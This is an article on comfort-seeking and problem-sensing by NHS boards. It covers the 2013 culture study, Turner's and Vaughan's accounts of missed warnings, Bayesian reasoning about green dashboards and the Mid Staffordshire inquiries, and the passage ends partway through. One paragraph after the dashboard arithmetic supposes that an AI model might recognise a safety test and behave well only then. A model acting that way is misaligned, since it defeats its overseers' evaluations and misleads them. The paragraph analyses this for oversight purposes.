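# Comfort-seeking and problem-sensing by boards and senior leaders

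## How boards learn about safety, and why they miss bad news

Comfort-seeking and problem-sensing are two ways for an organisation's leaders to find out whether its work is safe. Comfort-seeking leaders look for signs that all is well, while problem-sensing leaders look for trouble, starting with their own organisation. Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues introduced the terms in *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (2013), a large study of the National Health Service (NHS), England's public health system. They published it some months after a public inquiry reported on disastrous care at Mid Staffordshire hospital.

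Anyone who runs an organisation too large to watch in person depends on other people's accounts of it. This is as true for the directors of a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems as it is for hospital directors.

### What reaches a board

A board oversees an organisation and its chief executive. It typically appoints the chief executive, agrees the strategy and budget, and answers for the results, while managers run things from day to day. An NHS trust is a public body that runs hospitals or other health services in England. Its board includes executives and non-executive directors, whose job is to question the executives rather than manage the organisation. National opinion leaders interviewed for *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* thought it was a good sign when board members and staff gave much the same account of what was going on.

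Boards often do not learn about safety problems. Safety researchers call the staff who do the work the "sharp end", and the leaders and institutions that set its goals, rules and resources the "blunt end". The division is rough, since many people in a hospital both manage and treat patients, but there is a real distance between the two ends. In *Beyond metrics?* (Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods, 2015), a chief executive said that daily events at ward level tend to be "very invisible traditionally, remarkably so".

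Instead, the board mostly gets papers that managers write or approve. Much of the safety material comes as a dashboard, a summary page of indicators, often coloured red, amber or green. A hospital's dashboard might give infection rates, falls, waiting times and the standardised mortality ratio. This ratio is the hospital's deaths divided by the number expected for its patients, times 100, so a figure above 100 means more deaths than expected.

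Dashboards are useful because they put many quantities side by side, make trends visible, and can be read by a busy director in minutes. They also leave out a great deal, some of it because averages hide outliers. Suppose a hypothetical hospital has twenty wards, where nineteen carry out a safety check 98% of the time and one does so 60% of the time. The average is 96.1%, so if the threshold for green is 95%, the dashboard shows the board green despite the one ward's low rate.

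Other gaps come from how people produce the numbers. Staff who record an event must decide how to classify it, knowing how others may use that classification. Martin and colleagues warn that this can distort official records. Dixon-Woods and Martin (2023) write in *Organisational culture*, a chapter for NHS board members, that many of the indicators available to the NHS have inconsistent definitions and some data arrive too late to help. They add that safety is especially hard to measure, partly because nobody has agreed on one underlying thing to measure. Adding indicators can create another problem. A deputy director of infection control who loved dashboards told Martin and colleagues of a fear that they were getting so big that something would get lost in them.

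Boards can also learn from soft intelligence, which is knowledge drawn from what staff, patients or users say and what visitors see, and is hard to count. Leaders can gather it by listening, by shadowing staff for a shift, or on walk-rounds, where senior leaders visit a workplace to ask staff about safety. Soft intelligence can be hard to interpret, because a director who hears a nurse's remark about a ward for the first time often cannot tell whether it is a passing grumble or the only warning anyone will get.

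### Comfort-seeking, problem-sensing and assurance

Comfort-seeking means looking for reassurance that all is well, trusting favourable data too much and not seeking evidence that might contradict them. Problem-sensing means actively looking for weaknesses in one's own organisation, using several sources and not only the measures that outside bodies require. Dixon-Woods and Martin treat the two as ends of a spectrum and apply them to behaviour at every level, from a single team up to regulators and policymakers. The terms are better suited to describing behaviour than types of people, since the same board might examine its infection figures closely and accept its staffing figures without question.

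Comfort-seeking and problem-sensing leaders also respond differently to what they learn. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that where comfort-seeking prevailed, leaders could dismiss critical comments as "whining" or disruptive behaviour. Problem-sensing teams were wary of congratulating themselves, and when they found a fault, they often tried to fix the system around it as well as dealing with the individuals involved. Gathering more information does not by itself make a board problem-sensing. Dixon-Woods and Martin point out that a listening exercise or unannounced visit without serious follow-up can set learning back if staff come to see it as an inspection or an empty gesture.

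The difference between assurance and reassurance matters in what boards ask for. Assurance is confidence based on tested evidence, while reassurance is confidence based on being told things are fine. If a medical director tells the board that every ward now follows the new procedure for checking drugs, that is reassurance, even if the statement is true. The board has some assurance if somebody from outside those wards has watched a sample of drug rounds and the board sees the results, including the failures. The same distinction applies to more elaborate documents such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is meant to provide assurance, but directors who read only its conclusion are still relying on someone's word.

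### Three explanations of missed warnings

After a disaster, investigators often find that there were warnings nobody in charge acted on. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner tried to explain why by reading public inquiries, first into three major disasters and later into many more. His central idea was the *incubation period*. In his model, as the retrospective *Barry Turner: The Under-Acknowledged Safety Pioneer* describes it, an organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During the incubation period, events that do not fit those beliefs build up, unnoticed or misread, until an incident sets off the disaster and exposes them. Rescue follows, and eventually people revise their beliefs.

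Turner gave several reasons why the misfits go unnoticed:

- Fixed beliefs steer attention. People disregard complaints from outsiders, or they concentrate on a "decoy", a visible problem that hides a bigger one.
- Information gets lost or garbled in complicated situations.
- People break or neglect precautions, sometimes because the rules are out of date or because they do not know them, and nobody picks it up.
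- People are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down danger as it emerges.

When a near miss in surgery ends without harm, colleagues often take it as evidence of the surgeon's skill rather than as a warning, according to *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery*, a narrative review. The review describes a team that repeatedly accepts borderline oxygen levels after lung operations without calling for help. Because nothing goes wrong, the low readings begin to look normal.

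Turner's method has a weakness as a guide. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. A board that finds ignored complaints and outdated rules in its own organisation has learned that it resembles organisations that went on to have disasters, but it may also resemble many that never had one.

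Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied the question through a single case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built its booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber seals between the booster segments, but the temperature at lift-off was 36°F. Vaughan expected to find misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official report had led her to picture "amoral, calculating managers", but the original documents in the National Archives changed her mind.

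Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the managers followed NASA's rules. Over several years, engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the boosters as a normal risk, one incident at a time, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. She argues that nobody outside the group stopped them because of *structural secrecy*, the way in which the structure of organisations, and of their relations with regulators, impedes knowledge of what happens in the workplace. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. People in one department cannot see what another is doing, and specialists use language that outsiders do not follow. Rules meant to spread information widely produce more paper than people read, and executive summaries necessarily leave things out.

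NASA had a safeguard against this. Before each launch it held a Flight Readiness Review, where people from outside the working groups had the sole job of finding flaws in the groups' risk assessments. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on briefings from the groups they were reviewing, so they "could only challenge what was presented to them", as Vaughan puts it.

The last discussion before the launch shows the mechanism on a small scale. Thirty-four people at sites in three states talked by telephone, without video. At a critical point the contractor's staff left the line to confer, and its administrators overruled their engineers. When they came back and recommended a launch, nobody at the other sites knew that the engineers still objected. After the accident, two investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all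 the launches and found a clear correlation. The data had been available all along, but the working group had not charted it that way.

I find it hard to read this as a story about comfort-seeking, at least in the ordinary sense.

NASA's reviewers were adversarial, and they still missed the pattern. Vaughan holds that the conditions behind structural secrecy are common to all organisations, which is a large claim to base on one case, even one she documented thoroughly. Dixon-Woods and Martin use her term more broadly. They include comfort-seeking behaviour among the causes of structural secrecy, which makes it depend partly on leaders' attitudes, whereas in Vaughan's account it can arise without anyone being at fault.

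Those attitudes supply the remaining explanation, a *reluctance to know*, in which a warning is available but the leader does not take it up. Dixon-Woods and Martin write of complacency, over-optimism and even self-deception, and see the same tendencies in the financial crisis of the late 2000s. This could happen without any conscious dishonesty. A director who accepts that a ward is unsafe has to find money, confront colleagues and perhaps tell a regulator, but can avoid all of this by deciding that the ward's staff are habitual complainers. Poor indicators make that decision easier, because there is nearly always some technical reason to doubt an unwelcome figure.

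Reluctance to hear bad news is difficult to prove, though, because from outside, a leader who did not want to know looks much like one who never had the chance. The best evidence is usually a record that the warning reached the leader. The distinction matters because new channels of information help leaders who were uninformed because of how the organization is structured, but do little for leaders who discount the information they already get.

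These explanations overlap. Turner's list includes garbled information and the reluctance to fear the worst, and the other two accounts may help explain why an incubation period lasts as long as it does. In *Organizational Disasters*, Choo (2008) reviewed research and cases and reached a similar division into blind spots in what people believe, denial of risk, and structural impediments to the flow of information.

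The psychologists Rhona Flin and Laura Fruhen recommend that managers adopt *chronic unease* as a counterweight. Martin and colleagues describe it as a mixture of vigilance, a propensity to worry, imagination, flexible thinking and even pessimism. An uneasy manager who sees no incident reports from a ward for a month wonders whether staff have stopped reporting. But Martin and colleagues caution that relentless attention to the negative may not be productive, and *Making soft intelligence hard*, an interview study at three institutions, suggests that leaders who want to hear concerns must tolerate ambiguous signals and resist rushing into action. Unease alone also doesn't show managers how worried to be or which evidence ought to settle the worry, but some arithmetic helps with both.

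### How much a green page is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Of every 100 organisations, 20 have a serious hidden problem ("unsound") and 80 do not ("sound"). The dashboard is green in 90% of sound organisations and 70% of unsound ones. The board can also order an unannounced check, which finds trouble in 60% of unsound organisations and raises a false alarm in 5% of sound ones.

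| What the board sees | Unsound organisations (of 20) | Sound organisations (of 80) | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green dashboard | 14 | 72 | about 16% |
| Dashboard not green | 6 | 8 | about 43% |
| Unannounced check finds nothing | 8 | 76 | about 9.5% |
| Unannounced check finds trouble | 12 | 4 | 75% |

Each row is calculated the same way. Of the 86 organisations with a green dashboard, 14 are unsound, or about 16%. A board that started with a 20% chance of a serious problem has therefore learned very little from its green dashboard. A clean result from the unannounced check lowers the chance to about 9.5%, and a bad one raises it to 75%.

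The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is easiest to state in odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if unsound ÷ chance of this result if sound)

The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The fraction for the green page is 0.70 ÷ 0.90, about 0.78, so it lowers the odds only slightly. The fraction for the clean check is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, about 0.42. If the dashboard were green in 90% of unsound organisations too, the fraction would be 1, and the page, however carefully compiled, would be no reason for reassurance because it would be just as likely to be green in an unsound organisation as in a sound one.

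A year of green pages may be weaker evidence of safety than a board assumes, because a dashboard that is green only because it does not measure a problem will stay green the next month too. If each month were an independent test, twelve green pages would lower the chance of a serious problem to about 1%. In the extreme case, where every organisation's colour stays fixed all year, the chance stays at 16%, the same as after one green page.

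Warning people of a check weakens it in a similar way. Suppose notice gives managers time to tidy up, so the visitor now finds trouble in only 20% of unsound organisations and still raises false alarms in 5% of sound ones. A clean result then leaves about a 17% chance that the organisation is unsound, which is slightly worse than with the dashboard.

Real boards don't know these percentages, but they can roughly estimate one of them by checking what colour the dashboard was the month before each past incident.

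The same question applies to the safety tests that AI companies run on their models. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model with a dangerous tendency behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it may pass about as often as a model without that tendency. In that case, a pass should change the board's estimate very little.

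## Interviews and ward observation: the NHS study that drew the distinction

Dixon-Woods and colleagues define comfort-seeking and problem-sensing in two paragraphs of a ten-page paper, which *BMJ Quality and Safety* published online in 2013 and in print in 2014. The paper summarises a research programme funded by the Department of Health, which ran from 2010 to 2012, when Mid Staffordshire hospital was almost constantly in the news. The researchers wanted to know how far the hospital's failings were unique to it, since other trusts worked under the same regulators and rules.

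### What the researchers did

The programme had seven substudies. In one, researchers interviewed 107 senior people by telephone, all closely involved in quality and safety and some of them outside the NHS. In another, researchers followed seven cases: four hospital trusts, a chain of general practices and two improvement schemes, one of which involved dozens of organisations. They interviewed 197 people, from board members to frontline clinicians, and spent over 650 hours observing work in wards, general practices and emergency units.

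Ward observation is a check on the interviews. A chief executive and a nurse can both describe the same ward sincerely and be wrong, and an observer who has spent several shifts there is better placed to notice. People may behave better with a researcher in the room, but that is hard to keep up for weeks.

The other substudies relied more on documents and questionnaires. The team had 715 survey responses from patient and carer organisations, and held two focus groups and ten interviews to help interpret them. It gave questionnaires to 621 clinical teams and 34 boards, and analysed national staff surveys from 309 trusts. It also collected 793 sets of minutes from 71 boards, covering eighteen months, and read those from eight of the boards in detail.

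Virtually everyone the researchers interviewed said they were committed to safe, high-quality care. People would be expected to say this to a researcher, but the observers also saw a good deal of kind and competent work. They found what they called "bright spots" and "dark spots" within the same organisations, with some staff patient and courteous and others brusque or harried. The researchers attributed this unevenness mainly to unclear goals, poor systems and variable management, and to differences in how well organisations understood their own work.

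### Two sets of behaviour

All the trusts put time and money into collecting data, but they varied in whether anybody learned much from it or acted on it. The authors use the terms "comfort-seeking" and "problem-sensing" to describe this difference. They write that a comfort-seeking organisation had "data, but not intelligence". The table lists the behaviours they describe.

| | Problem-sensing | Comfort-seeking |
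|---|---|---|
| Aim | To find weaknesses in the organisation's systems | To manage outside impressions and be reassured that all is well |
| Sources | Required measures plus soft intelligence, such as unannounced visits, shadowing staff, swapping jobs briefly or sending in "mystery shoppers" who pose as ordinary users | A narrow range of methods, often chosen to show compliance |
| Good news | Caution about self-congratulation | Preoccupation with positive results |
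| Criticism | Active listening to patients and staff | Dismissal as "whining" or disruptive behaviour |
| Faults | Repairs to the organisation and its teams, beyond punishing individuals | A tendency to blame the behaviour and culture of frontline staff |

Where comfort-seeking prevailed, frontline staff tended to regard data collection as a tiresome exercise in accountability. Some thought its main purpose was to have somebody to blame. This could make comfort-seeking self-sustaining, because staff who expect blame have a reason to report less, and leaders who receive fewer reports may think there are fewer problems.

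Blaming the front line is the easiest of these behaviours to mistake for rigour. Frontline staff traced safety problems to weak systems, short staffing and poor leadership, while some senior managers, particularly the comfort-seeking ones, blamed the staff. The 2013 paper gives no worked example of this, but *How not to waste a crisis* (Martin, Ozieranski and colleagues, 2019) does. It drew on 99 interviews and 246 hours of observation at three hospitals, identified by false names. Three of its four authors had also worked on the 2013 study.

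At "Appleby", a run of serious incidents convinced leaders that safety needed attention. They attributed the problems mainly to the behaviour of clinical staff and responded with new rules, audits, spot checks and reprimands. Staff blamed shortages of people and resources and the state of the buildings. One senior sister, who had been giving patients oxygen for 28 years, now had to be assessed on whether she could put on an oxygen mask correctly. Another nurse objected to the three-page form for the assessment. Leaders at "Berryton" saw their hospital's errors differently. The chief operating officer thought the organisation was as much at fault as the individual, and that the vast majority of staff wanted to do a good job.

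Appleby doesn't fit either label well. Its leaders took the incidents seriously, checked up on the wards and pressed for change, which doesn't sound like comfort-seeking. Yet they settled on the explanation that Dixon-Woods and colleagues associate with comfort-seeking managers. Perhaps leaders can look hard for faults on the wards while staying comfortable about their own decisions on staffing and money. Or perhaps "comfort-seeking" covers a loose set of behaviours, and a board can show some of those in the table without the rest.

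The disagreement at Appleby also does not show that the staff were right, because people at every level have a motive to find the cause of a problem outside their own work.

### Priority thickets, innovations and deaths

Part of the pressure towards comfort-seeking came from outside the trusts. Boards and executives told Dixon-Woods and colleagues that many bodies set them targets, standards and incentives at once, and asked for the same information in different formats. The researchers called the result "priority thickets", meaning many overlapping or disjointed goals that take up much attention without giving clear direction.

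Some organisations coped with each demand by producing rules, procedures and forms, often more to show compliance than to improve safety. A board that does this can be very busy with quality work and still have little time to find out what it doesn't know. Board members rarely described clear, challenging and measurable objectives to the researchers. Clinical teams were generally even less clear about their objectives, and senior managers sometimes could not identify the teams in their own organisation or say who led them.

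A hospital chair made the same complaint in *governance survey 2024* (2025), for which NHS Providers, the membership body for NHS trusts, questioned chairs, company secretaries and other governance leads at the end of 2024. The chair said that each new scandal brings new reporting requirements and "Nothing ever drops off the other end." One chair's remark can't show how common the problem is, but it does describe how a thicket of requirements grows. Dixon-Woods and Martin add that measurement meant for managing performance can reward behaviours that keep problems hidden. If so, a regulator that responds to a scandal with another mandatory indicator may be making the next scandal harder to spot.

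The board minutes give a rough idea of where boards put their effort. The researchers counted innovations, which they defined as new processes or procedures that an organisation introduced deliberately and expected to bring significant benefit. They found 144 across 71 boards over eighteen months, or about two per board. Of these, 73 concerned productivity and 14 concerned safety, roughly one safety innovation for every five boards. The number of innovations fell from 62 in the first half of 2010 to 56 in the second half and 26 in the first half of 2011.

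These counts are an imperfect measure of innovation, because minutes contain what somebody chose to write down, and a ward or a committee can improve safety without the board recording an innovation. They also cover only three half-years, at a time when the government was planning a reorganisation of the NHS. More innovation would not necessarily have been better. The same researchers saw managers adopt improvement methods uncritically, with a touch of what the researchers call "magical thinking", and then abandon them after a burst of activity. Still, the gap between 73 and 14 is wide, and it fits poorly with the commitment to safety that almost everyone professed.

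Hospitals whose staff surveys showed positive and supportive climates tended to have lower standardised mortality ratios. Mortality was also lower where staff were healthier and more engaged, felt supported by their line managers, had well-structured appraisals, and could influence improvements at work. The analysis allowed for the type, size and location of each trust.

The surveys measured how staff felt about their work and their managers, not whether the board looked for problems, so this association does not show that problem-sensing saves lives. The overview does not report the size of the association. Better patient outcomes could also improve morale, since working in a hospital where patients do well is presumably more pleasant, or a third factor, such as ease of recruitment, could improve both morale and care.

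A few survey items relate more closely to these behaviours. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the trust acts to stop reported errors happening again rose from 3.47 in 2007 to 3.57 in 2011, while agreement that it blames or punishes people involved in errors fell from 2.75 to 2.68. The paper describes the gains on such items as very modest, given how much room there was for improvement.

### A shift in the definition

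In 2013, Dixon-Woods and colleagues defined comfort-seeking behaviours as "focused on external impression management and seeking reassurance that all was well". Ten years later, in their chapter for NHS Providers, Dixon-Woods and Martin kept reassurance-seeking in the definition but replaced impression management with "undue confidence" in the available data and an inability or unwillingness to look for contrary information. They cite the 2013 study as the basis for this definition and do not present it as a change.

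The two definitions would often, but not always, apply to the same boards. A trust's directors might know that the maternity unit is in trouble and be working on it, while giving the regulator a flattering account. Under the 2013 wording they would be at least partly comfort-seeking, because they are managing how outsiders see the trust. They would hardly qualify under the later wording, because nobody on the board has been fooled. Directors at another trust might care little about their reputation but sincerely believe a dashboard that shows no problems, and never check it. They would clearly fit the later definition, but would fit the earlier one only through its phrase about reassurance.

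The remedies differ too. If the main problem is a board performing for outsiders, regulators could help by asking for fewer displays and not punishing candour. A board that has deceived itself needs different evidence, or different people looking at it, whatever the regulator does. The later version is also easier to apply to organisations that few outsiders inspect, which until recently included most AI companies.

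The word "inability" doesn't distinguish leaders who are uninformed because of how the organisation is structured from leaders who are reluctant to know. For practical purposes, it seems better to treat an inability to find out as a fault in the organisation and to reserve "comfort-seeking" for leaders who could find out more but don't try.

The shift is one of emphasis, since the 2013 paper already mentioned the failure to listen to negative signals from staff, and the 2023 chapter still warns that preoccupation with outside expectations creates blind spots. In an interview published by THIS Institute (2023), a healthcare improvement research institute at Cambridge, Martin said that few organisations will fall fully into either category, and offered the two concepts as principles to aspire to and indicators of behaviour to avoid.

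### How soft intelligence turns back into comfort

Problem-sensing depends on soft intelligence, so it matters how leaders use that intelligence once they have it. Martin and colleagues examined this using the 107 telephone interviews from the 2013 study, which were conducted in 2011. Their paper therefore looks more closely at part of the same evidence and does not provide independent support for the study. Of the 107 people interviewed, 72 were managers, 47 of whom also had clinical roles. The interviewers asked everyone how they and others could know the state of quality and safety in their organisations.

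Many interviewees agreed that numbers were not enough, though some said so only when prompted. They found it hard to decide how much weight to give a worrying remark. The authors describe four ways leaders tried to make such information easier to manage, and argue that each can lose what made the information valuable.

*Aggregation* means looking for many reports that point the same way. One manager described collecting ten patient stories and drawing out their main themes, because nobody could look at every story separately. This keeps managers from acting on one person's bad day, but it gives the most weight to what most people notice, and they may have stopped noticing poor care where it has become normal. Another interviewee, who worked in clinical governance, had visited a relative in hospital and been horrified by the nurses' attitude, but could not point to a specific fault. The hospital's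 patient advice service was defensive. A manager who waits for ten similar stories would do nothing about that one, and would take false comfort from the lack of a pattern.

*Triangulation* means checking soft intelligence against harder data. A head of patient safety said that if somebody complained about cleanliness, the thing to do was look for supporting evidence in infection rates, an audit or a patient survey. A non-executive director spoke approvingly of "lots of soft intelligence to back up hard data". Such checks are sensible, but a ward can be dirty for months without a rise in infections. If a board dismisses complaints whenever its figures are good, it can't use complaints to find problems the figures miss.

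In *instrumentalisation*, leaders use a story to persuade others of something they have already concluded themselves. A medical director told a meeting of clinical directors about a patient who came to harm because there was no discharge letter, and a colleague thought the hospital should do much more of this. In another hospital, a clinician showed the finance director figures on long stays and then took him to the bedsides of some of the patients, and the director said he now saw what the numbers meant. Both stories seem to have persuaded people. But a story chosen to illustrate a known problem is unlikely to alert anyone to an unknown one, and leaders who regularly hear such stories may feel that they are listening to patients when they are mostly hearing what they already believe.

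Interviewees used patients in this way because they thought patients have no benchmark and may put up with poor care. Martin and colleagues argue that the lack of a benchmark can help, because patients who do not share the staff's sense of what is normal may notice what staff no longer see. The same may be true of junior doctors who rotate between hospitals.

*Systematisation* structures soft intelligence as it is collected. A chief nurse invited randomly selected patients to tell two executives what their care had been like, and everyone invited came. A head of nursing used cards that asked departing patients for the best thing about their stay and one thing the hospital could do better. Random selection addresses a bias, since people who come forward on their own are seldom typical. But an organisation that sets the questions beforehand will mostly hear about things it had already thought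 of, and can mistake a neat set of answers for a complete one. The meetings seem less exposed to this risk than the cards, because patients can raise anything with the executives. One board chair reported great resistance to looking at gossip, and said views had to come back "within a controlled system".

The researchers accept that all these methods have a place but object to relying on them alone. They also want leaders to have conversations without a set subject. Their examples include matrons on a unit for elderly patients who held "listening clinics", and a chief executive who spent part of a Saturday open day asking patients what had gone wrong. They concede that such conversations are slow work with unpredictable results. Somebody must also still judge which remarks deserve an investigation.

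The interviews record leaders' own descriptions of their practice, so they cannot show whether the trusts that held listening clinics found more problems than those that handed out cards. The authors also discuss a bleaker view, which they attribute to Hill, that managers distort local knowledge whenever they try to use it, because they translate it into their own terms. They reject this as too pessimistic, but their evidence against it is limited to what they call "glimpses" of better practice.

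In the same discussion, they caution against relentless attention to the negative and suggest that soft intelligence could also help leaders find out what is going well. They offer no data for this caution, and it is slightly at odds with their conclusion, where they endorse another writer's call for fleeting doubts about safety to be "seized upon and ruthlessly explored".

The two pieces of advice are probably compatible. A manager can pursue a doubt thoroughly once it has come up without making every conversation a search for faults. A nurse whose manager seems to ask only about problems may learn to say there are none. Dixon-Woods and Martin later recommended that organisations learn from "positive deviance", meaning units that do exceptionally well. This can help a board sense problems, because a unit that does well under the same constraints makes it harder to believe that poor results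 elsewhere are unavoidable.

### Can anyone measure the two behaviours?

Dixon-Woods and colleagues report that they combined the substudies through long discussion, without a formal protocol for weighing one kind of evidence against another, and they acknowledge that other researchers might interpret the data somewhat differently. Their 2013 paper had room for very little of the data, so readers cannot examine a trust that the team judged comfort-seeking and decide whether they agree. The paper also does not give the number of trusts that behaved in either way.

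The study also contains no scale for scoring a board and no test of whether problem-sensing improves care. The interviews and observation do establish, fairly convincingly, that experienced researchers saw both kinds of behaviour in the NHS and could describe them in enough detail for others to recognise. For example, one of the national opinion leaders interviewed for *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* borrowed the phrase "more problem-sensing than comfort-seeking" to describe good boards. Such recognition is some evidence that the distinction is useful, though people also readily accept flattering descriptions of what they already believe.

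Nobody seems to have published a scale for the two behaviours since, though researchers have measured related things. *Measuring and Assessing Healthcare Organisational Culture in the England's National Health Service* reports a survey of clinical governance leaders about the tools their trusts used to assess culture. The tools varied, and most trusts used only one. The leaders most often said their tool failed to capture incivility and rudeness (42% of responses), followed by staff morale (19%) and opportunities for whistleblowing and speaking up (16%). So even a trust that measured its culture might learn little about how it treated people who brought bad news.

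*Defining an integrative multidimensional framework for patient complaint management systems* comes closer, but only for complaint handling. Its criteria include whether an organisation uses complaints as early signs of risk, and the review behind them cites studies in which complaints came before safety incidents. An organisation could use complaints well and still be comfort-seeking about staffing or finances.

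A proper test would be difficult but possible. Several raters could score many boards from minutes, interviews and observed meetings, without knowing how safe each hospital was. If the raters broadly agreed, researchers could follow the hospitals for some years and see whether the scores predicted harm, allowing for differences in patients, money and staffing. Even a strong association would leave doubt about the cause. A good score for the board might partly reflect good wards, and Dixon-Woods and Martin caution against overestimating what leaders can do across large and scattered organisations, where each specialty or profession may have its own culture.

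A questionnaire for board members would be far cheaper than interviews and ward observation, but it would be flawed because the directors most inclined to seek comfort would probably be among the most confident that they were looking hard for problems.

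## The public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire hospital

Between 2005 and 2008, many patients at Stafford Hospital, a general hospital in the English Midlands, went without basic care. Staff left some of them in soiled sheets for long periods, put meals out of their reach, and did not come when they asked for help getting to the toilet. The trust that ran the hospital, Mid Staffordshire, was doing well by most of the measures its board followed. In February 2008 it became a foundation trust, which gave it more independence over its finances and management. Within weeks the Healthcare Commission, which then inspected hospitals in England, announced an investigation, and in March 2009 it published a highly critical report.

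Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired two inquiries into the Mid Staffordshire trust. *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010) recorded what patients and families had gone through and how the trust's leaders explained it. *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (Francis, 2013) examined why none of the many bodies that oversaw the trust had stepped in.

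### How the failures came to light

The first official warning came from death rates. In April 2007, a published guide to hospitals showed far more deaths at the trust than expected. Over the following months, the Healthcare Commission received or produced a series of alerts about particular conditions. It asked the trust about them and was unhappy with the response.

The other warning came from relatives. Julie Bailey's mother, Isabella, died in the hospital in 2007. That December Bailey wrote to a local newspaper, and she later led a campaign group, Cure the NHS, that kept the subject in public view. Francis credits mainly the families, and partly the mortality figures, with uncovering the truth. The families could not see the trust's data, but they had spent days at the bedside, where some washed patients, changed beds and corrected the medical records.

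### How the inquiries gathered evidence

The government set up the first inquiry mainly so that patients and families could tell their stories. The inquiry heard from 966 members of the public and 82 current or former staff, and took oral evidence from 113 witnesses, all in private. It had no power to compel anyone to attend, but all the staff it invited came except Martin Yeates, who was medically unfit. Yeates had been chief executive from 2005 to 2009, and his solicitor supplied a statement he had written for an earlier investigation.

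People chose whether to come forward, so they were not a representative sample of patients. A substantial minority had only praise for the hospital. Nobody cross-examined the families as a court would, and the inquiry seldom heard the staff's side of a particular incident. Francis still found the accounts persuasive, because so many were alike and because many families had complained before the Healthcare Commission's report could influence them. Of the 33 patients' cases that the inquiry heard in oral evidence, 22 involved significant concerns about continence care, and about half involved food and drink. Such evidence can show that bad care happened repeatedly and on several wards, but not what share of patients received it.

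The second inquiry was statutory and could summon witnesses. It examined the bodies that commissioned, supervised and regulated the trust, largely through their own minutes, letters and emails, and lawyers questioned officials about these documents in public. This gives an inquiry an advantage over the research interviews in the NHS culture study, where nobody would check a manager's account of past worries against the minutes of the meeting. The documents also make it easier to prove that a leader was reluctant to know, since they often record which warnings arrived and what people did next.

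### What the board saw and what the hospital held

| What the board mostly dealt with | What the hospital held |
|---|---|
| Finances, including a crisis at the end of 2006/07 that led to £10 million of cuts | A staffing review, begun after the trust had agreed to cut posts, which found that it had already been short of nurses |
| Access targets, above all the waiting time in accident and emergency | Staff who feared the sack if they missed the target, and persuasive evidence of attempts to fabricate records |
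| Complaints, summarised as broad themes | Letters describing similar failures again and again, each answered with an action plan |
| Outside ratings, including "good to fair" from the Healthcare Commission in October 2007 | Staff survey scores in the lowest 10% of trusts for job satisfaction, supervision and organisational climate |
| The bid for foundation trust status | Reviews by the Royal College of Surgeons that exposed dysfunction in the surgical division |

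Much of the information in the right-hand column never reached the board in a form that would have alarmed it. The trust often asked staff to investigate complaints about their own area, and their reports could be defensive. Managers then summarised the results, and non-executive directors took no part in the process. Francis found no evidence that anyone told the board what was in the complaints. One non-executive director, Mr Hindley, said he had "no idea about the magnitude of the problem" until Bailey and others spoke at a meeting of the trust's governors, which he called the most harrowing experience of his life.

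Staff said they got no feedback on incident reports and believed that managers discouraged reports blaming a shortage of staff, which made some of them reluctant to file any. The trust also failed to file serious incident reports for a number of deaths that led to inquests. Clinical concerns could reach the board only through the medical director and the director of nursing. The medical directors worked part-time and were reluctant to hold the role, and most consultants kept away from management.

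This looks like Vaughan's structural secrecy, but the board's own choices partly determined how much it could see. It did much of its business in private. It also regarded only strategy as its job and left operations to the executives, even though it knew that the systems for reporting on operations were poor. When it approved a plan to rearrange the wards, it relied on the executive who had designed the plan and did little to find out what frontline staff thought of it. Francis found no record that the board had considered or approved the part of the plan covering the medical wards, or the staffing change that left more healthcare assistants than qualified nurses. The staffing review took from December 2006 to March 2008, and even then the board chose to pay for the missing nurses in stages.

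Patient surveys did not always give a clear warning either. A later academic study put the trust well above average on both of its patient survey measures, and among the best fifth of trusts for respect and dignity. *First, do no harm* (2013), a summary of the public inquiry by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, mentions a 2007 inpatient survey that placed the trust among the worst fifth in several areas. The two results may come from different years or different questions. Patients' answers may also have been too favourable, since Francis found that many were reluctant to insist on basic care for fear of upsetting staff. A board that looked only at the respect and dignity score would have had credible evidence for a badly mistaken view of the trust's care.

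### How the trust explained its death rate

Brian Jarman, a professor at Imperial College London, developed the method used to calculate the trust's standardised mortality ratio. It covers 56 groups of diagnoses that account for about 80% of hospital deaths, and it adjusts for factors such as age, deprivation, type of admission and other illnesses. In one version of the figures for 2005/06, the trust had 878 deaths compared with 698.6 predicted by the model, a ratio of 125.7.

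Dr Foster Intelligence, a company that published these ratios and sold hospitals a tool for following them, released its annual guide in April 2007. It gave the trust a ratio of 127, the fourth highest in the country. The trust was shocked, because the tool had shown 114 a couple of months earlier. Much of the difference arose because the company had updated its national baseline and adjusted for more factors. But even 114 made the trust a statistical outlier by the tool's own test. The trust had bought the tool in February 2006. Staff opened it 52 times that March, while they were being trained, but averaged eight times a month over the whole period to March 2008.

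Six days after the guide came out, a doctor told the trust's executive governance group that the poor result was thought to be related to coding. Hospitals turn each patient's notes into standard codes for diagnoses, and the model uses these codes to estimate how many patients are likely to die. Suppose 100 patients die at a hospital where the model would estimate 100 deaths if the coding were complete. If the coders leave out many of the patients' other illnesses, the patients look healthier than they were, and the model might estimate only 80 deaths. The ratio would then be 125, even though the care was no worse than average.

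Dr Helen Moss, the director of nursing, wrote a paper on the subject, which the board received on 7 June 2007. She rightly asked whether the trust had a "significant clinical problem" and reported two checks.

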